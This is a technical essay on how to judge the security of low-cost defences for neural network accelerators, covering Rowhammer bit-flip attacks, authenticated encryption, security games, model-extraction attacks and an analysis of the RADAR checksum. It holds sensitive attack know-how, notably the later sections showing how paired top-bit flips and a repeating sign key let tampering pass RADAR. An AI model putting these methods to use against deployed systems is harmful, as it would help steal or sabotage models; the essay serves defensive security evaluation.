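# Judging the security of low-cost, non-cryptographic defences for neural network accelerators

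## The accelerator, its attackers and what a security guarantee is

A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, built to run the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of the data it works on sits in a separate memory chip. Anyone with access to that memory can copy a model that cost a great deal to train, or change it so that it gives wrong answers. The textbook protection is authenticated encryption, in which the accelerator encrypts whatever leaves the chip and attaches a short code that exposes tampering. This takes circuit area, energy and memory bandwidth, so engineers have proposed non-cryptographic defences, which use less of these resources and do without a standard cipher or authentication code.

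Designers of low-cost defences mostly argue from experiments. They run known attacks against a protected network and report that the attacks fail. Such experiments cover only the attacks the designers thought of, so they don't show how the defence would fare against an adaptive attacker, who knows the design (though not its secret key) and plans around it.

### How an accelerator runs a network

To the hardware, a trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Running it on an input means multiplying each layer's input values by weights and adding up the products. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a convolutional layer, a type widely used in image recognition, as seven nested loops around one line of code. That line multiplies one input value by one weight and adds the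 product to a running sum. The loops run over the images in a batch, the output and input channels, the two coordinates of the output and the two coordinates of a small filter.

The weights rarely fit on the chip, so the accelerator works through each layer in tiles, which are blocks small enough to fit in its internal buffers. Suppose a layer has 512 by 512 weights of one byte each, or 256 kilobytes in all, and the weight buffer holds 64 kilobytes. The accelerator then fetches the weights in four tiles. For each tile, it also fetches the matching inputs and spreads both over an array of processing elements, small arithmetic units that multiply and accumulate in parallel. It writes the finished sums back to off-chip memory, and the next layer reads them as its input.

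All of this follows a schedule set before the run starts. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a survey from MIT and Boston University, points out that accelerators generally run without conditional branches, so the time an operation takes reveals little about the data. The same regularity makes the memory traffic easy for an outside observer to interpret.

### Where the attacker stands

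An attacker positioned at the off-chip memory can read its contents, for instance by a cold-boot attack, which works because memory cells hold their data for a while after the power goes off. Lee and colleagues cite a demonstration on a commercial accelerator for small devices. The attacker can also alter the contents, either at close range with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse, or from a distance by a method called Rowhammer.

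A second attacker watches the bus between memory and accelerator. Encryption hides the data on the bus, but the address, timing and type (read or write) of each request stay visible. A region that the chip writes and then reads back holds the output of one layer, which is the input to the next, so it reveals a layer boundary and the size of the data passed between the layers. Regions that the chip only reads hold weights. Lee and colleagues describe attacks that recovered a network's architecture from such patterns alone.

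The third attacker measures the chip's power consumption or radiation while it computes. Both depend on the data in the circuits, so the attacker can use statistical methods such as correlation power analysis to test guesses about individual weights. The attacker does not always need a probe on the device. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) separates physical from remote attackers and lists power attacks carried out remotely on reconfigurable chips in the cloud. Weights are harder to recover than a cipher key, the classic target of these attacks, because many processing elements working at once blur the signal and because the weights contain far more data than a key's 128 or 256 bits. Many attackers therefore settle for the architecture instead of the weights.

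A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing against another, so careful designers state which attackers their defence doesn't cover. Xuan and colleagues treat everything outside the chip as hostile but exclude power and radiation measurements from their threat model. The attacker's prior knowledge also matters, because the most efficient tampering attacks require the full model, including its weights.

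### Bit flips and the top bit of a weight

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are packed in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, typically every 32 milliseconds or less in graphics memory. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows also lose a little charge. A Rowhammer attack opens a row often enough between two refreshes to flip a bit in a neighbouring row, so the attacker can change a victim's data without accessing it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) collects measurements showing that the number of openings needed has fallen from about 139,000 in the older DDR3 generation to about 10,000 in DDR4.

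What a flip does depends on how the memory encodes the weight. Many accelerators use quantized weights: whole numbers of 8 bits, each standing for a multiple of a fixed step size. The usual encoding is two's complement, in which a weight with bits b₇ to b₀ has the value

w / step = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀.

Flipping a weight's lowest bit moves it by one step, while flipping the highest (most significant) bit moves it by 128 steps and changes its sign. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 85, which becomes −43. Designers commonly choose the step so that the largest weight in a layer equals 127 steps. Flipping the highest bit therefore shifts a weight by slightly more than the largest weight in its layer, and flipping the lowest bit shifts it by less than a hundredth of that.

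Floating-point weights are even more fragile. In the common 16-bit format, a flip in the top bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), a single flip of this kind reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by between 56% and 80%.

Quantization limits the damage a single flip can do, and random flips in a quantized network are nearly harmless. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) showed that a few carefully chosen flips can still destroy the network's accuracy. The attack computes how strongly each stored bit affects the network's error and tries flipping the most influential bit in every layer. It keeps the flip that does the most harm, then repeats the search. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8%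 to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among a thousand classes. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Rakin and colleagues chose in software which bits to flip, but a real memory chip flips bits only in its weak cells, often with unwanted flips nearby. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) first maps the weak cells of a given chip, then places the model's memory pages to suit them. The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misclassify inputs carrying a trigger. On three commodity DDR4 chips, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs stayed above 83%.

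### The cryptographic baseline

Authenticated encryption for off-chip memory usually combines a cipher, a message authentication code (MAC) and a counter. The cipher is AES, the worldwide standard, in what cryptographers call counter mode. To write a block of data, the accelerator takes these steps:

1. It raises the block's version number by one.
2. It joins the block's address and version number and runs AES on the result with a secret key. The output is a pad, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key.
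3. It combines pad and data by exclusive-or (XOR), bit by bit, and sends the result to memory.
4. It computes a MAC over the block with a secret authentication key and stores this short tag as well.

To read the block back, the accelerator regenerates the pad, which it can do before the data arrives, and removes it with a second XOR. It then recomputes the MAC and compares it with the stored tag. A mismatch means that the data has changed.

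The version number prevents two versions of a block from sharing a pad. If they did, an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and obtain the XOR of the two plaintexts. Encryption does not prevent bit flips, because in counter mode flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit in the decrypted data. A Rowhammer attacker without the key could still move an encrypted weight by 128 steps. The MAC detects this change. A MAC alone does not stop a replay, in which the attacker puts back an old block with its old, valid tag. Including the version number in the MAC stops replays, provided that the attacker cannot also roll back the version number.

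General-purpose processors keep so many version numbers that they store them off-chip, protected by a tree of further authentication codes whose root stays on the chip. Accelerators can often avoid the tree because their schedule is known in advance, and the chip can use it to work out how many times it has written each block. Lee and colleagues regard this as the main saving in recent designs. Most of the remaining overhead then comes from encrypting and authenticating all traffic.

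### Three cheaper families

Checksums are a simpler alternative to the MAC. One design stores the sum of each row of weights. Another replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones among the other bits is odd or even. RADAR (2021) stores two bits for each group of weights. Lee and colleagues note that plain checksums can fail when an attacker flips several bits or alters the checksum along with the data.

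Obfuscation leaves the information in place but makes it hard to use. A permutation stores the weights in a fixed secret order, for instance by reordering the rows and columns of a matrix. Partial encryption encrypts only the most important weights, in the hope that the rest are of little use to a thief. Related schemes disguise memory traffic by splitting layers, issuing dummy requests or mixing accesses across layer boundaries.

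Shuffling is meant to counter attacks that measure power or radiation. The accelerator performs its multiplications in a fresh random order in each run, and may also assign them at random to processing elements, so that a given moment in the recording no longer corresponds to a known weight. Lee and colleagues also use the word for secretly reordered storage, but a stored permutation stays the same from run to run, so an attacker can collect evidence about it over time.

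Lee and colleagues end their survey's part on off-chip memory by comparing the two kinds of defence. They write that authenticated encryption may struggle to keep up with faster memories, since running many cipher engines in parallel takes area and energy. Non-cryptographic defences have low overhead, but they "often lack the theoretical guarantee of security", so the lower overhead has to be weighed against the level of security. Lee and colleagues accept that empirical results can demonstrate security in practice, and they call for principled analysis in future work.

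It cites six works as examples of such results. Three are checksum schemes: the row sums of Ozen and Orailoglu (2020), the parity bits of Burel, Evans and Anghel (2021), and RADAR. The others, P3M (2019), BNN-Flip (2024) and a secure weight mapping by Zou and colleagues (2022), protect a different kind of machine, chips that compute inside the memory array. None of the six deals with disguised traffic. The remark does not cover shuffling, which the survey discusses elsewhere, asking for more study of the security trade-offs. Lee and colleagues say that a certain kind of argument is "often" missing, which leaves room for exceptions. They do not call any of these defences broken.

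### What counts as a guarantee

A security guarantee has four parts: a class of attackers, a goal those attackers pursue, a bound on their chance of reaching it, and the assumptions under which the bound holds. Take a MAC with a 64-bit tag. The class contains everyone who can read and rewrite the off-chip memory but lacks the key. Their goal is to get the chip to accept a changed block. The bound is a chance of about 1 in 2⁶⁴ per attempt, which is a security level of 64 bits. The assumptions are that the MAC algorithm is sound, that the key stays secret and that version numbers never repeat. In symbols, for every attacker A in the class,

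Pr[A reaches the goal] ≤ ε.

A security guarantee must hold for every attacker in the class, but an experiment measures the success of only one, A₀. The best attacker's success rate is at least as high as A₀'s, so the measurement gives a lower bound on it. If A₀ succeeds half the time, the defence has a serious problem. If A₀ never succeeds, the lower bound is roughly zero, which adds almost nothing to what was already known. Experiments are still needed to check assumptions about physical hardware, because mathematics cannot establish them.

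GPU memory has recent examples of both. Some NVIDIA cards offer an error-correcting code that repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of data and detects any two. This is a guarantee, with a class (faults of at most two bits per block), a goal (an unnoticed change) and a bound of zero. With three or more flips, the code may "repair" the block to a wrong value. GPUHammer produced about 16 flips per gigabyte, few enough for the code to handle, and NVIDIA recommended that customers switch it on. The researchers warned that attacks with more flips might overwhelm the code, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

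Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *GPUThor* that earlier attacks were inefficient, partly because the GPU merges repeated requests to the same row. They spread the requests to prevent this merging, and timed the hammering around the memory's built-in countermeasure. On four types of card, with error correction off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, and found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With error correction on, an RTX A6000 had a detected but uncorrectable error about once an hour. The card took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting one, during which the attacker's program could use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues also gained full control of the host system with error correction on.

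These results are consistent with the mathematics of the code. They refute the beliefs that Rowhammer could not put two or three flips into the same block and that a detected error does no harm. Both beliefs rested on the weakness of the attacks known at the time. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, in The Next Web, fairly calls NVIDIA's advice correct for the attacks that existed. It also reports that the researchers found no flips on HBM or GDDR7, two other memory types. Like the reassuring 2025 results on error correction, this finding covers only the attacks tried so far.

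A guarantee can come without cryptography. Zhang and colleagues, who also find that existing defences against bit flips offer no formal assurance, built a tool that checks a given quantized network against every attacker who can change up to m weights or other parameters, flipping at most n bits in each. The attacker's goal is to alter the network's answer on a specified range of inputs. The tool first computes a set that contains every output the attacker could cause. If that set is too coarse to settle the question, the tool translates the question into an exact optimization problem. When it reports that no attack succeeds, no attacker within these limits can succeed. The test networks were small, with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, and the tool reported no successful attack for most of them.

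By default, m is 1. Zhang and colleagues justify this by the difficulty of causing several flips with Rowhammer, which was a reasonable view in early 2025. At the highest rate measured in GPUThor, a stretch of memory large enough for ResNet-18's 93 million bits would contain about 4,000 cells that can flip, if they are spread evenly and error correction is off. Whether an attacker could flip several useful cells together depends on where those cells are, but it is now hard to justify assuming that only one parameter can be altered in such memory. The proofs still hold for the attacker they describe, but covering a stronger one requires running the verification again with a larger m.

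## Stating what the defence must achieve and against whom

To make a security claim testable, a designer must specify which asset the scheme protects, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can observe or change and how often, and what counts as a successful attack. Without these details, nobody can prove or refute a statement such as "the scheme protects the model".

### The four choices

The asset to be protected may be the weights, the architecture, the user's input or the correctness of the output. Lee and colleagues add availability, since a driving system that answers too late can do harm without giving a wrong answer. Protecting one asset can expose another. A checksum that halts the chip whenever it detects a change keeps wrong answers from reaching the user, but it also lets an attacker stop the service by flipping one bit.

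Intermediate results are easy to leave off the list of what a defence must protect. Suppose a scheme hides the weights but stores each layer's inputs and outputs in readable form. In a layer with 512 inputs, each output is a sum of 512 products, so each recorded run gives one linear equation in that output's 512 unknown weights. After 512 runs on linearly independent inputs, the attacker can solve for the weights, up to rounding error. If the layer replaces negative outputs with zero before storing them, the attacker needs more runs, but the method still works.

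Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK*, a survey of attacks that reverse-engineer networks through hardware, distinguishes attackers with black-box access (inputs and outputs only) from those with white-box access (the architecture and all weights). Hardware attackers often fall between the two. An attacker trying to steal the weights doesn't have them yet, but one planning to flip bits in them may know them all. A checksum should therefore withstand someone who knows every weight it covers.

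The attacker's access includes both where they can reach the hardware and how many attempts they can make. Lee and colleagues note that some threat models for GPUs trust memory stacked in the same package as the processor, because the connection is hard to probe. The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each forgery attempt has a 1 in 2³² chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts per second can expect to succeed in about 50 days.

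Success needs the most care. A thief may want the exact weights, a copy that is as accurate on the original task, or a copy that agrees with the original on every input. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, use a common definition of the last goal that leaves room for error. A copy g is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to a network f if, over a stated set of inputs,

Pr[ |g(x) − f(x)| / |f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

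With all four choices made, a claim for a checksum might be that an attacker who knows the design and every weight, but not the key, and who alters the off-chip memory up to a thousand times, has at most a 2⁻³² probability of getting the chip to use a changed weight. Any attack within these limits that succeeds with a higher probability refutes the claim.

### Why the design counts as known

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and it suits hardware well because the attacker can often buy the chip. Lee and colleagues mention that stripping a chip layer by layer and photographing it has revealed an entire design. An owner can replace a leaked key, but replacing a leaked design means making new chips. Designers may still keep the details confidential,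 which may slow attackers down, but the claimed bound shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

The TraintoDefend defence illustrates the risk. It changes how similar a network's weights are to one another, to hinder attackers who reconstruct weights from the network's outputs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it by adapting the step in which the attacker sorts measurements by neuron. Researchers who study power measurement already usually assume that the attacker knows the design. Most earlier attacks on networks assume the attacker has the implementation details, according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026).

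### Four games

Cryptographers define a security goal as a game between a challenger, who operates the defence with a secret key, and an attacker, who attempts a specific task. The attacker's advantage is how much their chance of winning exceeds that of blind guessing. A defence has k bits of security if no attacker within the stated limits has an advantage above 2⁻ᵏ.

**Forging weights.** The challenger draws a key K, computes a check value t = C_K(W) for the weights W, and stores W and t. The attacker reads both and replaces them with W′ and t′, where W′ differs from W. The attacker wins if C_K(W′) = t′, and the advantage is the probability of winning. The security claim should state any further limits on the attacker, such as allowing only a few flipped bits in W′ if the defence is aimed only at Rowhammer, or forbidding changes to t if t stays on the chip.

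One security goal is that an attacker can't tell which of two weight sets is being protected. The attacker chooses two sets of equal size, W₀ and W₁. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one, protects it and shows the attacker the resulting memory contents. The attacker then guesses which set it was, with advantage |2·Pr[right] − 1|. A secret permutation fails because the attacker can choose all zeros for one set and all ones for the other, and reordering the weights doesn't hide the difference.

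**Telling two architectures apart.** The attacker names two architectures, and the challenger runs one of them. The attacker sees the address, time and type of every memory request, and guesses which one ran. A network with a thousand weights and one with ten million can produce the same traffic only if the small one makes far more memory requests than it needs. The rules therefore have to limit the choice to a family of similar networks or permit some stated leakage, such as the total amount of traffic. Permitting leakage requires a way to measure it.

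**Learning from noisy traces.** The challenger draws a secret weight from a distribution that the attacker knows. The attacker chooses q inputs, receives one trace for each and guesses the weight. Qaiss and colleagues model what a trace contains. The chip adds up products in a register, so that the running sum changes from zᵢ to zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + wᵢ·xᵢ. In the Hamming-weight model, the trace reveals how many bits of the sum are one. In the Hamming-distance model, it reveals how many bits change from one sum to the next. Real measurements add noise. The advantage is

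Pr[right with q traces] − Pr[right with none].

The claim has to state both q and the noise level, since an attacker can average noise away with enough traces.

A design need not do well in all four games, provided its designers say which ones it is meant for. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) aims to protect an accelerator's inputs, results, weights and intermediate values, and to detect unauthorized changes if the user switches that option on. Its threat model trusts only the accelerator chip and its manufacturer, so the host processor that issues the commands is untrusted. The threat model also treats the network's structure as public and excludes power and radiation measurements, so GuardNN makes no claim about telling architectures apart or about power traces. It does claim that traffic and timing are independent of the weights and inputs, but only for accelerators without dynamic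 pruning, a technique that skips work depending on the data. A customer who needs to keep an architecture secret can see from the threat model that GuardNN won't do this.

### One pad, one weight; one pad, two weights

The game of telling weights apart is small enough to play by hand with a single 8-bit weight. Let the weight be 85, or 01010101 in binary. The challenger draws a pad r uniformly from the 256 possible bytes, say 11010010, and stores the XOR of the two:

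01010101 ⊕ 11010010 = 10000111.

For any stored byte c and any candidate weight w, exactly one pad, r = w ⊕ c, encrypts w to c. So Pr[c | w] = 1/256 for every w, and the attacker learns nothing about the weight from c. The attacker's advantage is zero, even with unlimited computing power.

Now the challenger hides a second weight, 87 or 01010111, with the same pad and stores 10000101. The attacker takes the XOR of the two stored bytes. The pad cancels:

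10000111 ⊕ 10000101 = 00000010 = 85 ⊕ 87.

Each stored byte is still uniformly random on its own, but only 256 of the 65,536 possible pairs of weights remain. An attacker who knows one weight from a public model can compute the other. In the game, the attacker names the pairs (0, 0) and (0, 1), checks whether the stored bytes are equal, and wins every time.

A fresh random pad for every weight would need as much secret storage as the weights, so real designs compute their pads in counter mode. GuardNN builds its counters from the memory address, the number of inputs processed and the number of writes. The untrusted host may supply the counter for reading intermediate results but not for writing them, so a false value produces a wrong decryption and no repeated pad. The weights can keep a constant version number while they are unchanged. If an owner stored an updated model at the same addresses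 under the same key and version, the attacker could see exactly which bits the update had changed.

### Why definitions made for ciphers fit badly

A cipher key is short and uniformly random, and an attacker normally needs all of it. Weights have none of these properties.

A large number of secret bits is weak evidence that a defence prevents theft. For example, a scheme could perfectly hide the lower four bits of each 8-bit weight and leave the upper four readable. In a network the size of ResNet-18, about 46 million bits would stay secret, and guessing all the weights exactly would be harder than guessing the key of any cipher in use. But the thief would already have a coarse copy of the whole network, which may work well enough or need only a little retraining.

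Comparing weights one by one can also mislead. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into a neuron that uses ReLU, along with its bias, and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. A copy that behaves identically can therefore differ from the original in nearly every weight. Conversely, a few missing weights can affect many inputs. In one of their attacks, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but more than a quarter of the inputs they sampled depended on a missing weight.

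Qaiss and colleagues compared power analysis of ciphers and neural networks by simulating an attacker who receives the modelled leakage without noise. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover a full AES key, but could need more than 150,000 to copy even a simple network exactly. Rounding is part of the reason. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so adding a much smaller product to a sum of 8 changes nothing, and different candidate weights then produce identical traces. Deeper layers are also harder to attack because their values vary less from input to input, which leaves the attacker less to compare.

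Approximate copies required far fewer traces. A simple eight-layer network took 5,000 and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000, though 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. These figures describe one method of attack, so they cannot serve as a security bound. They do show that the number of traces needed depends strongly on the definition of success and the network's depth, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little.

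Depth is only one of the ways networks differ, and there is no standard network on which to test a defence. Cryptanalysts have spent decades attacking the same AES, but networks vary in size, number format and training history, so a test result for one may not hold for another. Attackers also start with different knowledge. If an owner fine-tuned a secret model from a public one, an attacker with the public model already knows most of the secret weights approximately, which may be enough to undo a permutation.

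If a scheme hides everything, as encryption does, designers can keep the strict game in which the attacker picks both weight sets. A guarantee in that game covers every network and every public prior. If a scheme hides less, the challenger should draw the secret network from a stated family and give the attacker the public prior. The attacker then wins by producing a copy that agrees with the original on a stated share of realistic inputs. A bound in this weaker game holds only for the stated family.

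### The floor set by the network's own answers

A deployed network gives answers, and answers carry information about the weights. An attacker who may use the device can ignore its hardware and simply submit queries, so no hardware defence can push the leakage below what the answers reveal. The most it can promise is that for every attacker A with access to the hardware there is an attacker S of similar effort, with access to the answers alone, such that

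Pr[A succeeds] ≤ Pr[S succeeds] + ε.

The least an attacker can learn depends on whether they see the accelerator's outputs. GuardNN encrypts its outputs for the remote user, so a malicious host learns nothing from them. In a security game where the attacker tries to tell which of two weight sets is in use, an attacker who may submit queries must choose two sets that give the same answers. Otherwise, a single query could reveal which set it is.

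The main method for recovering exact weights relies on the fact that, as an input to a ReLU network moves along a line, the slope of the output changes only where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker looks for these points by checking where f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x) is not zero. The change in slope there gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The attacker then determines the sign and moves on to the next layer. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network of 100,000 parameters this way with about three million queries. However, errors and missing information accumulate with depth. Liu and colleagues reached eight layers of eight neurons using roughly 300 million queries, but with sixteen neurons per layer, their full attack stalled at the seventh layer. They assumed a known architecture, unrestricted inputs, raw numerical outputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

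Attackers no longer need all of these. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) used only the predicted class to copy trained networks with sixteen neurons per layer and four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of test inputs, which were random noise rather than images. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also used only class labels, and recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Recovering the layers' some 2,550 filter weights took under 13 hours and about two billion queries. Hiding the architecture may not help. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recovered it exactly for several networks of about this size, mostly by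 reusing measurements that the weight attack needs anyway. *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2026) used numerical scores to extract weights from a compact VGG-style network.

The largest result concerns Transformers, the architecture behind language models. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a block of just over a million parameters with less than half a query per parameter. The attack also worked on blocks that computed in 16-bit arithmetic, where the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. But the weights were synthetic, and the attacker could feed arbitrary vectors into the block and read its full output vector. A language model normally accepts text and passes it through many blocks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction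 of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports work on real Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, again with direct access to one part of a layer. Such access is unrealistic for a customer of an online service, but more plausible for someone who can read and alter unprotected intermediate results in off-chip memory.

For exact weights, the demonstrated floor is high for small classifiers but still low for complete large models, so hardware defences still have plenty to protect. This floor will rise as query attacks improve, so a security claim should refer to whatever the answers reveal, not to today's best attack. For approximate copies, the floor is already high even for large models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges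 with its Claude models, to train their own models on the answers. Encrypting the accelerator's memory does not prevent this kind of copying.

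## Weight checksums and the chance that tampering passes

The security game for a checksum is forgery, which the attacker wins if the chip accepts altered weights. Designers usually report how many bit flips from a known attack their checksum caught. For the simpler schemes, one can also calculate the attacker's chance of winning, and the two figures can differ greatly.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed RADAR, an early scheme, to defend against the progressive bit-flip attack, a 2019 method that searches for the few most damaging bit flips. Their paper describes the scheme in enough detail to calculate the chance that tampering passes.

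### How RADAR signs a group of weights

Li and colleagues first studied the attack itself. They ran it 100 times, with ten flips each, on two image classifiers with 8-bit weights. On ResNet-20, all 1,000 flips hit the top bit of a weight, and on ResNet-18, 913 did. Most of the targets were small weights, within 32 steps of zero, which the flip turned into some of the largest in the layer. RADAR therefore concentrates on the top bit. It computes a two-bit signature for each group of G weights as follows:

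1. It forms the group from weights that lie a fixed distance apart in memory. At a distance of 8, the first group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on. This is called interleaving.
2. It gives each weight a sign sₜ, either +1 or −1, taken from a secret 16-bit sign key. Each layer has its own key.
3. It adds up the signed weights: M = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_G·w_G.
4. It keeps two bits of the sum: S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

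The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The owner computes the signatures once, from clean weights, and stores them on the chip, where the threat model assumes the attacker cannot reach them. During a run, the chip recomputes each signature from the weights it has just fetched. If the result differs from the stored signature, the chip sets every weight in the group to zero and continues the run.

A top-bit flip raises or lowers M by exactly 128, so any odd number of flips changes S_B. Two flips leave S_B unchanged. If both move M in the same direction, M changes by 256, which S_A detects, but if they move it in opposite directions, they cancel out and neither S_A nor S_B changes.

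Suppose a group of four weights, 12, −5, 40 and −9, has the signs +, −, − and +. The sum is 12 + 5 − 40 − 9 = −32, which gives the signature (1, 1). An attacker flips the top bits of the second and fourth weights, turning −5 into 123 and −9 into 119. The new sum is 12 − 123 − 40 + 119 = −32, so the signature still matches even though two weights near zero are now close to the largest possible value. If the fourth sign had been −, the sum would have gone from −14 to −270 and the signature from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the chip would have detected the tampering.

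### What the tests measured

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The flips alone reduced the network's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. After the chip zeroed the flagged groups, accuracy recovered to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights and 66.33% with groups of 128. The abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, which the results tables don't support. With groups of 512, the signatures took up 5.6 KB and a simulated run took 1.83% longer, or 0.58% without interleaving. ResNet-20 is a much smaller network and needed smaller groups. With groups of eight, its accuracy recovered from 18.01% to 81.07%, using 8.2 KB of storage and 5.27% more time.

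Li and colleagues also estimated how often an attack would escape detection entirely. They flipped ten randomly chosen top bits in a layer of 512 weights and repeated this a million times. The attack went undetected at a rate of 10⁻⁵ with groups of 32 weights and 10⁻⁶ with groups of 16. They expected full-sized networks to be even safer.

### What an adaptive attacker gets

Suppose that the attacker knows which weights share a group but knows nothing about the signs, and that the signs are independent and random. The attacker flips k top bits in one group, where k is even. Each flip moves M up or down by 128 with equal probability. If j of them move it down, M changes by

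128·(k − 2j).

The two signature bits record ⌊M/128⌋ modulo 4, so the change passes exactly when k − 2j is a multiple of 4, meaning that j and k/2 are both even or both odd. Like the number of heads in k fair coin tosses, j is even half the time, so the chance of passing is 1/2 for any even number k of flips in a group.

RADAR is less likely to catch flips in lower bits. Flipping bit b changes M by 2ᵇ, and the signature changes only if M crosses a multiple of 128. If the remainder of M after division by 128 is evenly spread, RADAR catches a single flip with probability about 2ᵇ/128. This may explain why it missed 0.4 out of ten flips in the ResNet-18 tests, where 87 of the 1,000 recorded flips were in lower bits. If all 87 were in bit 6, the formula gives 9.57 flips caught out of ten.

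The sign key may weaken the check further. It has only 16 bits, and the published pseudo-code uses the next bit for each weight. If the key starts again when it runs out, the first and seventeenth weights in a group always have the same sign. An attacker can then flip one weight's top bit from 0 to 1 and the other's from 1 to 0. The changes cancel whatever the key is, so the chip accepts them. Groups of eight or sixteen weights would avoid this, but the ResNet-18 design has groups of 512, with 32 weights for each bit of the key.

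| Change to one group | Chance that RADAR accepts it |
|---|---|
| One top-bit flip (bit 7) | 0 |
| One flip in bit 6 | about 1/2 |
| One flip in bit 5 | about 3/4 |
| One flip in bit 4 | about 7/8 |
| Any even number of top-bit flips, independent signs | 1/2 |
| Two opposite top-bit flips where the key repeats | 1 |

As the first row shows, RADAR is guaranteed to detect a change to an odd number of top bits in a group, but only if the attacker changes nothing else. Against pairs of flips, its security level is one bit, because a pair goes undetected with half of all keys, or zero bits if the key repeats. The attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the key, although Li and colleagues considered that the 2¹⁶ possible keys "provide for sufficient security".

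An attacker who can query the network may also be able to learn the key. Zeroing a group affects the network's answers, so the attacker may notice whether a pair of changes passed. Each observation reveals whether two signs are equal. With a repeating 16-bit key, fifteen well-chosen pairs reveal how all the signs compare, and the attacker can then choose changes that are certain to pass.

The random-flip test could not have revealed any of this. Ten random flips in sixteen groups escape detection only if every group receives an even number of them, which happens in about one round in 1,900. The signs of the changes must also leave the checksum unchanged in every affected group, which happens in about one in 26 of those rounds. The expected miss rate is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁵ for groups of 32. The same calculation gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of 16, and both figures agree well with the measurements.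 Nearly all of the apparent security comes from how rarely random flips pair up. An attacker who deliberately puts all ten in one group succeeds 25,000 times as often. Running the test for a billion rounds would only have given a more precise miss rate for random flips.

The attacks found by progressive search have the same limitation. The search selects the flips that do the most harm to an unprotected network, and its objective does not include getting past a check. Li and colleagues observed that these flips mostly fell in different groups and relied on this when designing the signature.

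### Attackers who know about the checksum

Li and colleagues tested a "knowledgeable attacker", who knows that a checksum guards the top bits. In one experiment on ResNet-20, the attacker added ten more bit flips in the opposite direction to cancel the effect of the first ten on the checksum. Detection fell sharply without interleaving, but stayed near its usual level with interleaving because the attacker didn't know which weights shared a checksum and so paired the wrong ones.

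This result depends on keeping the interleaving secret, and the only secret is the distance between neighbouring members of a group. The experiments set it equal to G with an extra offset of 3, so an attacker who has read the paper would try that first. Even if the owner picked the distance at random from a thousand candidates, an attacker would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it and then a 1 in 2 chance of passing the check. Together these give a 1 in 2,000 chance of success per attempt, a security level of about 11 bits. The test shows that RADAR resists an attacker who knows roughly how it works, which is a weaker standard than Kerckhoffs's principle.

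Interleaving can help an attacker who is limited to about one useful flip per memory page of 4,096 bytes, as is sometimes the case with Rowhammer. A group of 512 neighbouring weights would fit inside one page, so the attacker could not place two flips in it. If the group's weights are spaced 512 apart, they extend over 64 pages, and the attacker can pair flips from different pages.

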